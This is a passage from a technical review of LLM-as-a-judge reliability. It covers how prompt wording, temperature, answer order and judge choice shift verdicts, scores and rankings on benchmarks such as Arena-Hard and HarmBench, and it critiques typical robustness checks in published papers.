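| Interaction | $\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k,o} \lVert P_{ko} - P_k - P^o + \bar p\rVert^2$ | Chooses the candidate shown first under half of the instructions and the one shown second under the rest |
| Call | $\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k,o} (1 - \lVert P_{ko}\rVert^2)$ | Chooses between the two candidates at random on every call |

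The interaction component matters because averaging over both orders can hide a wording effect. The judge in the interaction row chooses each candidate half the time under every instruction, so its prompt component is zero. But if the evaluator uses only one order, every verdict depends entirely on the wording.

In the opening example, the prompt component is 0.005 at temperature 1, 0.107 at 0.2 and 0.5 at 0, while the call component falls from 0.495 to 0.393 to 0. The sum is always 0.5. Feng and colleagues derive the general form for two instructions that favor opposite candidates equally strongly. If $a$ is the difference between the two verdicts' logits, then

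$$U_{\text{prompt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh^2\!\Big(\frac{a}{2T}\Big), \qquad U_{\text{call}} = \frac{1}{2\cosh^2\!\big(a/(2T)\big)}$$

In this model, cooling turns random disagreement into disagreement between wordings without changing the total.

### Why a few calls exaggerate the wording effect

In practice, evaluators estimate these probabilities from only a few verdicts. A judge that ignores the instruction and picks a candidate by tossing a fair coin might choose candidate 1 in both of two calls under one instruction and in one of two calls under another. The observed frequencies, 100% and 50%, would look like a wording effect even though the difference was due to chance.

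The prompt component measures how much likelier two calls are to agree if they share an instruction. An evaluator who simply puts the observed frequencies into the formula compares every call with itself as well as with the others, and a call always agrees with itself. With two calls there are four comparisons (first with first, first with second, second with first, second with second), and two of them are automatic matches. The coin-tossing judge therefore appears to agree with itself 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Automatic matches make up a larger share of the comparisons within one instruction than of those across all instructions, so the estimated prompt component is too high. With $R$ calls for each combination of instruction and order, the average excess is

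$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

With 48 instructions and four calls per combination, the coin-tossing judge would have an apparent prompt component of 0.061, although the true value is zero.

The correction counts agreement only between distinct calls, which makes the estimate right on average, however noisy the judge. Individual estimates can fall below zero when the true effect is tiny. Feng and colleagues keep negative estimates because discarding them would push the average up again.

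The correction needs at least two calls per combination. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how large a benchmark scored by language models needs to be, explains that noise cannot be estimated from a single run, and uses three runs.

Feng and colleagues tested the correction by giving Qwen3.6-27B six copies of one instruction and treating them as different instructions, so the true prompt component was zero. With two calls per combination, the estimate was 0.041 without the correction and −0.005 with it.

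The correction also reversed the order of two judges' estimated sensitivity to wording. On 50 items with six instructions and four calls per combination, the corrected estimates were 0.005 for Qwen and 0.018 for Gemma-3-27B. Qwen's uncorrected estimate was higher than Gemma's, at 0.025 compared with 0.019, because its calls were much noisier. Qwen is probably less sensitive to wording than Gemma, but this is not certain, since one of the study's intervals for the corrected difference excludes zero and a more conservative one just includes it.

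### The cooling experiment

Feng and colleagues then ran two judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, at temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0 with written reasoning switched off. They used 40 items, half from JudgeBench and half from LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction. Each judge saw every item under 48 instructions and with the answers in both orders. Four calls per combination at each temperature gave 46,080 calls per judge. The table gives the corrected estimates.

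| Judge and temperature | Call | Prompt | Order | Interaction | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, 1 | 0.354 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.147 | 0.036 | 0.299 |
| Qwen, 0 | 0.006 | 0.054 | 0.178 | 0.052 | 0.290 |
| Gemma, 1 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.139 |
| Gemma, 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.128 |
| Gemma, 0 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.126 |

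Lowering the temperature almost eliminated Qwen's call noise, but its prompt component rose nearly fivefold (95% interval 3.3 to 8.5 times), to 0.054. That is about the value we would see if, on 11% of the items, half the instructions led Qwen to choose one candidate and half led it to choose the other, while the wording had no effect on the remaining items. At temperature 1, the equivalent share is about 2%. Gemma had little call noise to begin with, and its prompt component rose by only 0.014.

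Qwen's uncorrected prompt estimate was 0.055 at both temperature 1 and temperature 0, so the rise appears only after the correction. At temperature 1, about 0.043 of the estimate was excess from call noise, while at temperature 0 nearly all of it was a real difference between instructions.

Lowering the temperature raised the overall agreement between Qwen's verdicts under different wordings from 0.57 to 0.71, because call noise fell by more than the other components of disagreement grew. An evaluator who will make only one call per item may therefore reasonably prefer the lower temperature. But repeated calls average out most of the disagreement at temperature 1 and almost none of it at temperature 0.

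*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge in regular use normally has one fixed instruction, so the influence of that wording stays in all its scores. Even three wordings give only an imprecise estimate of that influence. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adds that averaging over more wordings and calls reduces the error from those sources but not the influence of the temperature itself. Messing recommends reporting, alongside the main estimate, how the result changes with temperature.

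JudgeSense ran its judges at temperature 0 where it could. On its scale, rewording in the experiment would reduce agreement by about 0.11 for Qwen at temperature 0 and 0.02 at temperature 1. For Gemma, the reductions would be about 0.06 and 0.04. Rewording might therefore have reduced agreement less on JudgeSense's pairwise tasks at temperature 1.

In the cooling experiment, the rate at which Qwen's verdict changed when the candidates swapped places fell by only 0.02, even though the order component more than tripled. A fall in call noise offset the growing dependence on order. The same offset may explain why *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found almost no change in contradictory verdicts between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9, but that study has no separate estimate of call noise to check this against.

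### New items, new instructions and the question of meaning

Forty items are a small sample, and the most conservative interval for the original rise included zero for both judges. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with new calls, items and instructions, and fixed their analysis plans before collecting the data.

| Test | Rise in Qwen's prompt component | Rise in Gemma's |
|---|---:|---:|
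| Original experiment | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Fresh calls, same items and instructions | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| 120 new items from LLMBar and JudgeBench | 0.042 | 0.011 |
| 80 new items from RewardBench 2 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 120 new items from all three benchmarks | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| 24 new instructions, original items | 0.039 | 0.011 |

The prompt component rose in every test, and the intervals for all five new tests excluded zero. This is strong evidence that the effect is real for these two judges, although on two of the three sets of new items Qwen's rise was clearly smaller than in the original experiment.

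On many items, lowering the temperature did not raise the prompt component. Over the original items and the first 200 new ones, Qwen's prompt component rose on 177 items and fell on 55. Decreases are expected where most instructions favor the same candidate, though some may be estimation noise. Gemma's prompt component rose on 64 items, fell on 12 and stayed the same on the other 164.

The 48 instructions might also differ in meaning, and some of the prompt component would then be a correct response to different requests. No human checked whether their meanings matched. Two language models compared each instruction with the original and judged all 48 equivalent. They also flagged all four instructions whose meaning the researchers had changed on purpose. A third model, trained to detect whether one text implies another, also found no differences among the 48.

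Twelve of the instructions provide better evidence because they contain the same five sentences in different orders, so their vocabulary is identical and their meaning is unlikely to differ. Lowering the temperature still raised the prompt component by 0.038 for Qwen and 0.013 for Gemma, close to the results for the full set. Differences in meaning are therefore probably not the main cause of the rise, but a human check of the other instructions would still be useful.

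The larger gap in the evidence is that only two judges were tested, both open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters that gave pairwise verdicts without reasoning first. The result may not apply to judges that reason in writing, because cooling can change which line of reasoning they follow. In a separate test on 32 items at temperature 1, letting Gemma reason raised its call component from 0.013 to 0.093 and lowered its estimated prompt component from 0.013 to 0.002. The rise in the call component held up on 80 further items, but the fall in the prompt component is less certain. Nobody can run the cooling test on commercial judges that always reason and have a fixed temperature.

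### How cooling produces ties

Lowering the temperature can strengthen a judge's preference for one position, just as it can increase the difference between wordings. If a judge chooses candidate 1 with probability 0.55 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, at temperature 0 it always chooses whichever candidate comes first. Evaluators often show each pair in both orders to cancel this preference, but in this case the votes split evenly between the candidates.

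Feng and colleagues tested this with separate four-call votes, each using two instructions with the candidates in both orders. Qwen's votes split two against two 19.1% of the time at temperature 1 and 38.8% at temperature 0. In every tie at temperature 0, Qwen had chosen the first candidate in all four calls. The first candidate was always labeled A, so the preference could be for the label rather than the position. Gemma's order component barely changed, and its ties rose only from 6.9% to 7.8%.

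The extra ties came mostly from close items. Ties rose by 37 percentage points on the 18 items where Qwen had no more than a weak preference at temperature 1, but by less than one point on the 19 items where it clearly favored the correct candidate.

Whether lowering the temperature seems to improve accuracy depends on how the evaluator scores ties. When a two-against-two split counted as an abstention and earned no credit, Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.9 points from temperature 1 to temperature 0. When a fair coin decided each split, accuracy on the same votes rose by 8.0 points. The 9.8-point gap is half the increase in ties, because a coin picks the correct candidate half the time.

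With only 40 items, neither change in accuracy is clearly different from zero, but the gap between the two rules is. The gap appeared again when the calls were rerun (8.4 points) and on new items (3.9 and 4.4 points). Across 240 items, lowering the temperature raised accuracy under the coin rule by 2.9 points (interval 1.0 to 4.7) and had no clear effect under the abstention rule.

Under that rule, lowering the temperature also reduced Qwen's wrong choices by 12.8 points, while raising its abstentions by 14.7 points. By these estimates, the lower temperature is better if an abstention is less than about 87% as bad as a wrong choice. The data clearly support the lower temperature only if an abstention is less than about 17% as bad.

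If ties don't count as correct, a stronger dependence on order can lower accuracy even when the judge's average preference for the correct answer stays the same. Suppose a judge picks the correct candidate 60% of the time in either order. In a vote of four calls, two in each order, it gets a correct majority 47.5% of the time and a tie 34.6% of the time. Now suppose it picks the correct candidate 100% of the time when that candidate comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second. The average is still 60%, but correct majorities fall to 36% and ties rise to 64%. If a coin flip broke ties, accuracy would instead rise from 64.8% to 68%.

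This also affects whether extra calls are worthwhile. On the last set of 120 new items, Feng and colleagues compared a four-call vote with a single call. The table gives the change in Qwen's accuracy from voting, in percentage points.

| Tie rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstain, no credit | −3.4 | −11.5 |
| Fair coin for two-against-two splits | +5.4 | +1.7 |

At temperature 1, voting with ties broken by a coin flip improves accuracy because it averages out random variation between calls. At temperature 0, calls vary so little that voting helps little. If ties earn no credit, voting at temperature 0 lowers accuracy far more, because a single call shows the candidates in only one order and returns a choice even when the opposite order would reverse it and make the vote a tie.

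## When changed verdicts change an evaluation's conclusion

Most people who use an evaluation see only its overall result, such as an average score, a ranking or a pass rate. Random changes in verdicts mostly cancel out in that result, especially when there are many items, but a severity shift doesn't. If a rerun changes the winner at random on 100 of 500 items, the numbers of changes in the two directions typically differ by about 10, or 2% of the items. With 5,000 items and the same share of changes, the difference is typically only 0.6%. A stricter instruction that turns a fifth of the verdicts from pass to fail lowers the pass rate by 20 percentage points in both cases.

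### A score as a sum of effects

A simple model splits the average score of system $s$ under instruction $v$ into parts:

$$S_{sv} = \mu + a_s + b_v + c_{sv} + e_{sv}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the system effect $a_s$ is how far the system scores above or below that average across instructions. The instruction effect $b_v$ raises or lowers all systems' scores equally, as a pure severity shift does. The interaction $c_{sv}$ is the instruction's additional effect on this particular system, and $e_{sv}$ is noise. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses a fuller version with terms for items, judge models and temperature.

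The gap between two systems X and Y under the same instruction is

$$S_{Xv} - S_{Yv} = (a_X - a_Y) + (c_{Xv} - c_{Yv}) + (e_{Xv} - e_{Yv})$$

The instruction effect cancels out, so it cannot change the ranking. The interaction between system and instruction reverses the ranking if it favors the weaker system by more than the difference between the system effects.

For example, suppose a company releases a system only if its average rating is at least 7 out of 10. It could use a plain instruction, a strict one, or one that tells the judge to reward concise answers. Leaving out noise, the averages might be:

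| | Plain | Strict | Concise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System X | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| System Y | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Leader | X by 0.4 | X by 0.4 | Y by 0.2 |
| Reaches 7 | Both | Neither | Only Y |

The overall average is 7.0, and the system effects are +0.1 for X and −0.1 for Y. The instruction effects are +0.5 for plain, −0.5 for strict and 0 for concise. The interaction adds 0.1 to X's score under the plain and strict instructions and subtracts 0.2 under the concise one, with the opposite signs for Y. Switching from plain to strict doesn't change the ranking or the gap, but both systems go from passing to failing. Switching to concise reverses the ranking. Averaging over all three instructions gives 7.1 for X and 6.9 for Y, so only X would pass.

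Adding items reduces the noise but not the instruction effect or the interaction. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, Messing simulated evaluators who each computed a 95% confidence interval from one judge and one instruction. With 2,000 comparisons, the interval contained the average over three judges and five instructions only 78% of the time, because the extra comparisons had narrowed it but left it centered on the result from that one judge and instruction.

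### Why a uniform change can affect systems unequally

The pass mark in the example applied to averages. If it applies to each answer instead, even a uniform shift in severity can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system's ten answers all score 7, while another system has six 9s and four 3s. With a pass mark of 7, their pass rates are 100% and 60%. An instruction that lowers every score by a point changes the rates to 0% and 60%, although the first system still has the higher average.

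Two-label judging is safer in one respect. If a judge labels a share $h$ of truly harmful responses as harmful, and a share $f$ of harmless ones, a system with a true harmful rate $r$ gets a measured rate of

$$f + (h - f)\,r$$

If $h$ is larger than $f$ and both are the same for every system, the judge ranks the systems correctly but multiplies the gaps between their true rates by $h - f$. With $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, true rates of 20% and 10% become 26% and 18%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. With $h = 0.5$ and $f = 0.02$, the same true rates become 11.6% and 6.8%, and the gap shrinks to 4.8 points.

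*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this protection for rankings fails with three or more score levels. For instance, suppose a judge gives a 3 to every answer that deserves a 2. A system whose answers all deserve a 2 then averages 3.0 instead of 2.0. It overtakes a better system with 40% 1s and 60% 3s, whose average stays at 2.2, even though the judge applies the same rule to both.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

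An evaluator who had tried only one of the three instructions in the example would not know that the others lead to different conclusions. Social scientists have the same problem when they choose how to process their data. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers run the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results.

Steegen et al. demonstrated this on a published study of fertility and religiosity. The original researchers had decided which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, whether a woman who was dating counted as single, and which participants to exclude. Their analysis found a statistically significant effect (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. found 120 reasonable combinations of these choices, and only 7 gave a significant result, which is about the share to expect if there were no effect.

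A *specification curve* displays such results by arranging the estimates in order and showing the choices behind each one (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026). If all the high estimates share a choice, that choice probably matters.

Researchers disagree about how to read a multiverse. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes an "estimate-centric" reading, based on the spread of results, from a "specification-centric" one, based on how each choice affects them. The spread depends on which versions the analyst includes. In the example above, Y leads under one of three instructions, but adding two more that reward concision would make it three of five. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) says that a multiverse should contain only analyses that someone is prepared to defend, because including any others can make a sound result look fragile. A judge that rates answers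 from 0.74 to 1.48, for example, would add spread that is barely relevant to ordinary evaluations.

### Eight versions of the Arena-Hard judge

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, applied this approach to Arena-Hard in October 2026. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. Yorke chose this pair because its published result was close to even. The answers stayed fixed while the judging instruction varied in three ways:

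- It used Arena-Hard's own criteria or criteria that put accuracy first.
- It asked for reasoning before the verdict or for the label alone.
- It did or did not describe the task as coding assistance.

This gave eight configurations. Yorke ran the default three times and the others twice, all at temperature 0. Yorke showed the judge each pair in both orders, and the average of the two verdicts determined whether GPT-4.1 mini won, lost or tied. A score of 50 means the two models did equally well. Like a specification curve, the table orders the results from the lowest score to the highest.

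| Score | Criteria | Reasoning | Coding description | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on a rerun |
|---:|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 49.36 | Original | No | No | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| 49.48 | Accuracy | No | No | 46.6% | 2.0% |
| 49.74 | Accuracy | No | Yes | 44.3% | 3.4% |
| 49.92 | Original | No | Yes | 37.7% | 7.0% |
| 52.96 | Accuracy | Yes | No | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| 53.09 | Accuracy | Yes | Yes | 28.2% | 19.3% |
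| 53.45 | Original | Yes | No | (default) | 21.2% |
| 53.87 | Original | Yes | Yes | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The scores differ substantially only between the label-only configurations and the ones with reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini leads narrowly when the judge reasons first and is about level with o3-mini when the judge gives only a label. Under the original criteria, most changed outcomes were new ties. The tie rate rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while the winner reversed on only 4.0% of prompts. The label-only version also dropped other instructions, such as the one to look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

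The accuracy-first criteria changed 26.9% of outcomes but lowered the score by only 0.49 points. Much of the change in outcomes was call noise. Subtracting the average rate at which outcomes changed when the two configurations were rerun, much as JudgeSense does, leaves 6.7 percentage points. In earlier runs, from May, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes and moved the score by only 0.18 points.

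Between the first two runs of the default, 56 outcomes moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini. These 105 changes mostly cancelled out, leaving a net movement of seven toward GPT-4.1 mini and raising its score by 1.2 points. Its rank among 28 models still changed, from 11th to 7th and back to 11th in the third run, because several neighboring models scored within about two points of it. The other 27 models kept their published results, so rerunning the whole leaderboard could change the ranks further.

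### Twelve ways to ask whether a response is harmful

Safety benchmarks often report an absolute score, the share of harmful requests with which a model complied. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much this score depends on the judging instruction. Six models answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses at temperature 0 under twelve instructions. Each instruction told the judge either to assess each claim separately or to judge the whole response, and either gave it the role of a safety expert or did not. Each of these four combinations had three wordings, and all twelve instructions defined harm the same way.

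The last column of the table applies an invented rule that a model's harmful rate must be below 20%.

| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Instructions under which it passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 3 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 8 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 10 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12 of 12 |
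| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |

Much of the variation came from wording alone. DeepSeek V3's rate was 17.8% with an instruction that began "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" and 35.1% with one that began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". Zhang did not repeat any instruction to measure random variation between identical calls, but such variation cannot explain a difference this large. Even if a tenth of the 400 verdicts changed at random, the rate would typically move by less than two points.

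These opening sentences may not be the only cause. For DeepSeek V3, the wording numbered 3 gave the highest rate and the one numbered 2 the lowest in all four combinations. If the wordings were unrelated, all four orders would match only about once in 216 tries. Wordings with the same number therefore probably share something else, perhaps in the message that presents the request and the response. The paper describes the structure of that message but doesn't print its text.

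The effect was also concentrated in copyright requests, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across instructions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. All the instructions define a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. This definition is easier to apply to a request for help with hacking than to one for copyrighted text. A benchmark with few copyright requests might be much less sensitive to the choice of instruction. Without human labels, Zhang couldn't determine which instruction gave the most accurate rates.

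Messing found much less sensitivity to wording on another safety benchmark, AILuminate. Across 141 responses, wording on its own contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, compared with 43.8% for the choice of judge. But the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%. If a wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, its average effect can be close to zero, but an evaluator who uses only one judge still gets the full shift in that judge's scores. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern on other tasks. Prompting strategy on its own explained 1.2% of the variation in scores, and its interaction with the judge explained 5.6%.

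### When rankings hold

Zhang's harmful rates varied a great deal across instructions, but the order of the models hardly changed. In the published rates, only two of the 15 pairs of models swapped places: GLM-5 and Sonnet under two instructions, and Kimi and Sonnet under one. Zhang also reports that the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet reversed in 83.6% of simulated resamples of the requests. That figure overstates the instability, because a resample counts if any two of the twelve instructions give different orders, which would often happen with two models whose rates are nearly equal.

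Other tests of the instruction or the judging method also found similar rankings despite differences in individual scores or labels. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two alternative instructions changed the score scale of judges that rated mathematical solutions, but the rank correlations between instructions stayed above 0.9. Each rating was an average of 64 calls, which removed most of the noise between calls. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compared many methods of judging search results with language models. The methods' individual labels varied widely in how well they agreed, but most methods ranked the search systems similarly, with Kendall's tau generally above 0.85.

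Rankings can also stay the same when a judge is rerun. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare ten models with a fixed baseline, ten times at temperature 0. Pairs of runs disagreed on about 5% of verdicts, but the top one, top three and top five models were the same in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a less stable judge, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. Gemini's 5% disagreement rate is far below the 21.2% in Yorke's default configuration, partly because Yorke chose two closely matched models.

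Changing the judge model is a harder test of whether an evaluation's conclusion holds. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers by nine systems on 4,000 items that people had already voted on. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only modestly with the individual votes (kappa 0.30), but its ranking differed from the human ranking on just two of the 36 pairs of systems. GPT-6 Luna's ranking differed on 15 pairs. Luna favored Anthropic's systems much more than the human voters did, and adding more items doesn't cancel this kind of interaction between judge and system.

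### Single verdicts, absolute rates, gaps and rankings

Uses that depend on single verdicts are the most vulnerable, because errors can't average out across prompts. In Yorke's October runs, only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome in all 17 runs. On one programming problem in the May runs, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three worked examples and o3-mini's passed them all, yet the default judge recorded a decisive win for GPT-4.1 mini. When Yorke repeated the same configuration in August, the verdict reversed. Such errors can affect anyone who uses single verdicts as training labels or to flag individual responses for safety review.

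Averaging verdicts into an absolute score or rate removes most of the call noise but none of the instruction effect. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) therefore recommends a stricter measure of reliability for comparing scores with a fixed threshold or across studies. This measure counts differences in the general level of scores as error, while a measure for rankings can ignore them. Absolute scores also depend on the choice of judge. In Ayyagari's tests, the same answers averaged 7.64 on MT-Bench with one judge and 9.58 with another.

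The gap between two systems' scores is more reliable than either score, but its size can still change with the instruction. DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful rate than GLM-5 under all twelve of Zhang's instructions, by 5.0 to 15.3 points. An evaluator using any of the twelve would therefore find DeepSeek more harmful, but a claim that it is 15 points more harmful depends on which instruction they used.

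Changed verdicts are least likely to alter a ranking when the systems are far apart. When two systems are close, their order depends on a very small gap, and the benchmark often has too few prompts to measure it reliably. With Gemini as the judge, Ayyagari could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighboring systems on Arena-Hard, and a judge that always repeated its verdicts exactly would have left just as many unresolved.

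## How robustness checks are usually run

Yorke, Zhang and Ayyagari set out to study judges. Most papers that use a judge are about something else, such as a training method or a new benchmark, and their authors check the judge in a paragraph or a page of an appendix. The check usually goes like this:

1. The authors fix one configuration and produce their main results with it.
2. They draw a subset of the items, or pick one of their benchmarks.
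3. They run the judge on it again at one or two other temperatures, or with one reworded instruction.
4. They reduce the comparison to a statistic such as a correlation, a rate of agreement or the order of the systems.
5. If the number looks good, they call the judge robust, usually without having named a threshold beforehand.

Because step 3 changes one setting at a time, the check cannot show whether wording affects scores more at a low temperature than at a high one. Some researchers also never repeat the original setting, so they cannot separate the effect of the change from random variation between calls.

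### Five published checks

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* is about finding and reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. Its judge rates replies from −10 (extreme rejection) to 10 (extreme sycophancy). The temperature check used 30 replies, 10 each from a rejecting, a neutral and a flattering level.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) test whether AI agents act on things that are not there, such as a button missing from a web page. The judge, o4-mini, scores an agent's next action 0 if it is hallucinated, 1 if it is incomplete and 2 if it is faithful to the context. The researchers ran the judge twice at temperature 1 and compared its verdicts with those at temperature 0.

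*What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o as a judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a recommended quotation fits a passage and how novel it is. Its robustness check compares the ratings at temperature 0 with the average of three samples at temperature 0.7.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. GPT-4o judges whether the enlarged parts support the model's answer ("relevance"). It also tries to answer the question from those parts alone, and the share it gets right is the "sufficiency" score. The robustness check uses one of the paper's benchmarks, V* Bench, with two other temperatures, one alternative set of instructions and a second judge model.

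In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, with separate scores for the whole reply, the reasoning and the final response. The researchers reworded GPT-4o's instruction and correlated the new scores with the original ones.

| Study | Items | Instructions | Temperatures | Repeats | Statistic | Conclusion |
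|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* | 30 | Original | 0, 0.5, 1 | 5 | Average spread of repeated scores 0.07, 0.59, 1.01; rank correlation with intended level 0.88, 0.89, 0.88 | The judge keeps the relative order |
| Zhang and colleagues (agents) | 160 | Original | 0, 1 | 2 runs at 1 | Same verdict as at 0: 84.9% and 81.9% | Stable |
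| Zhang and colleagues (quotations) | Not stated | Original | 0, 0.7 | 3, averaged at 0.7 | Mean scores and order of three systems | Stable under sampling noise |
| Liu and colleagues | 170 to 191 per system | Original and one alternative | 0.2, 0.5 | Not stated for the reruns | Scores and order of three systems | Main comparison robust |
| Hu and colleagues | Not stated | Original and one alternative | Not stated | Not stated | Pearson correlation 0.67 (whole reply), 0.91 (response), 0.58 (reasoning) | Consistent |

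These papers are only examples. Measuring how common each practice is would take a systematic audit of published papers, and there seems to be none. Such checks don't always give good results, as Mao's test of label names on astronomy questions showed.

### Correlations miss shifts and stretches

A Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of scores follow a straight line. It stays at 1 if a rewording lowers every score by the same amount or shrinks every score by the same factor.

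Either change can matter, depending on how the scores are used. Hu and colleagues use theirs to build training data, pairing two replies to the same prompt only if their harmfulness scores differ by more than a threshold, set at 0.5. If a rewording made the judge halve every score, the new scores would have a correlation of 1 with the old ones, but the highest possible score would be 0.5. No two replies could then differ by more than 0.5, so the training set would be empty.

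The scores also decide how much the training concentrates on the reasoning and how much on the response. The weight on the reasoning is

$$w_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{d_{\text{reasoning}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}} + d_{\text{response}}}$$

where each $d$ is the difference between the two replies' scores for that part. If both differences are 0.6, each part gets half the weight. If a rewording halves only the reasoning scores, the reasoning gets a third, although the correlation for each part is still 1.

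The published correlations are well short of 1. A correlation of 0.58 means the reasoning scores under one instruction explain only about a third of the variance in the reasoning scores under the other. Hu and colleagues call all three values consistent because they "exceed moderate levels", which is a lenient standard for scores used to set training weights.

The 0.58 does not show that wording was the cause, however. The check has no second run with the original instruction, and two identical calls might have correlated no better. It is also hard to compare with the 0.91 for the response, because a correlation depends on how different the items are. If two runs add independent noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ to true scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected correlation is about

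$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\epsilon^2}$$

If a judge has a noise level of 0.1, and half the replies deserve a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.9, then $\sigma$ is 0.4 and the correlation is 0.94. If the replies are more alike and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the correlation for the same judge is 0.50. Final responses that either refuse or comply outright could therefore produce a high correlation even if the judge is no steadier on them. The average difference between the two scores of each reply would be easier to interpret.

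### A rank correlation can be high because the items are easy

Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it misses any change that preserves the order, including an uneven one that pushes the high scores closer together. In the sycophancy check, averaging five scores per reply also hid most of the variation between repeated calls to the judge.

The choice of items made the test even easier to pass. The full set of replies has seven levels of sycophancy, from −3 to +3, and the check used only −3, 0 and +3. In the paper's main validation of these levels, the judge's average scores for those three were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5. A typical spread of one point cannot close the 15-point gap between −3 and 0. Among the levels left out, +1 and +2 averaged 9.7 and 9.9, slightly above +3. The judge barely separates these three levels, so noise would show up as changes in their order.

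A correlation of 0.88 also does not, by itself, show that a judge distinguishes neutral replies from flattering ones. A judge that gave all ten rejecting replies the same low score and all twenty others the same high score would make no such distinction, but its scores would still have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the three intended levels. The actual judge's averages show that it did make some distinction between neutral and flattering replies.

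The other statistic, the spread of repeated scores, did show the effect of temperature. But an average spread doesn't show how the noise is distributed across replies. At temperature 0.5 the median spread was 0, so at least 16 of the 30 replies got the same score five times. The other replies, at most 14, must have had an average spread of at least 1.26 points, more than twice the reported average of 0.59. The spread within each temperature also doesn't show whether scores are higher or lower overall at one temperature than at another. If every score were two points lower at temperature 1 than at 0, neither the spread nor the rank correlation would change.

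The 30-reply check in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* also did not test the judging instructions used to compare ways of making a model less sycophantic. Under those instructions, the judge decides whether a reply shows particular features, such as validating the user. Some of the methods scored close together, at 0.33 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Agreement has no direction

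The share of verdicts that match between runs reflects every changed verdict, whereas a mean or a ranking can stay the same when individual verdicts change. However, it does not show the direction of the changes, so it cannot be used to distinguish a consistent shift toward harsher or more lenient verdicts from scattered changes in both directions.

Zhang and colleagues narrow this down for their agents by also reporting how many of the actions scored 0 at temperature 0 scored 0 again, which was 84.5% in the first run and 83.1% in the second. These percentages fit 71 such actions, of which 60 kept their score in the first run and 59 in the second. In the second run, 29 of the 160 verdicts changed, so 12 changed from 0 to another score, and the other 17 could have changed to 0 or between 1 and 2. That run could therefore have had from 59 to 76 hallucinated actions, or 37% to 48%, compared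 with 44% at temperature 0.

That is a wide range for a benchmark whose main result is a hallucination rate. Six of the models it tests have overall rates between 29% and 34%. A uniform shift would not change their order, but the researchers could have checked whether the rate had moved by counting the moves in each direction, without making further calls.

Agreement of 82% to 85% may be high enough for comparing average rates, but at temperature 1 the judge no longer flags about one in six of the actions it had flagged as hallucinated.

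### An unchanged ranking says little about scores and gaps

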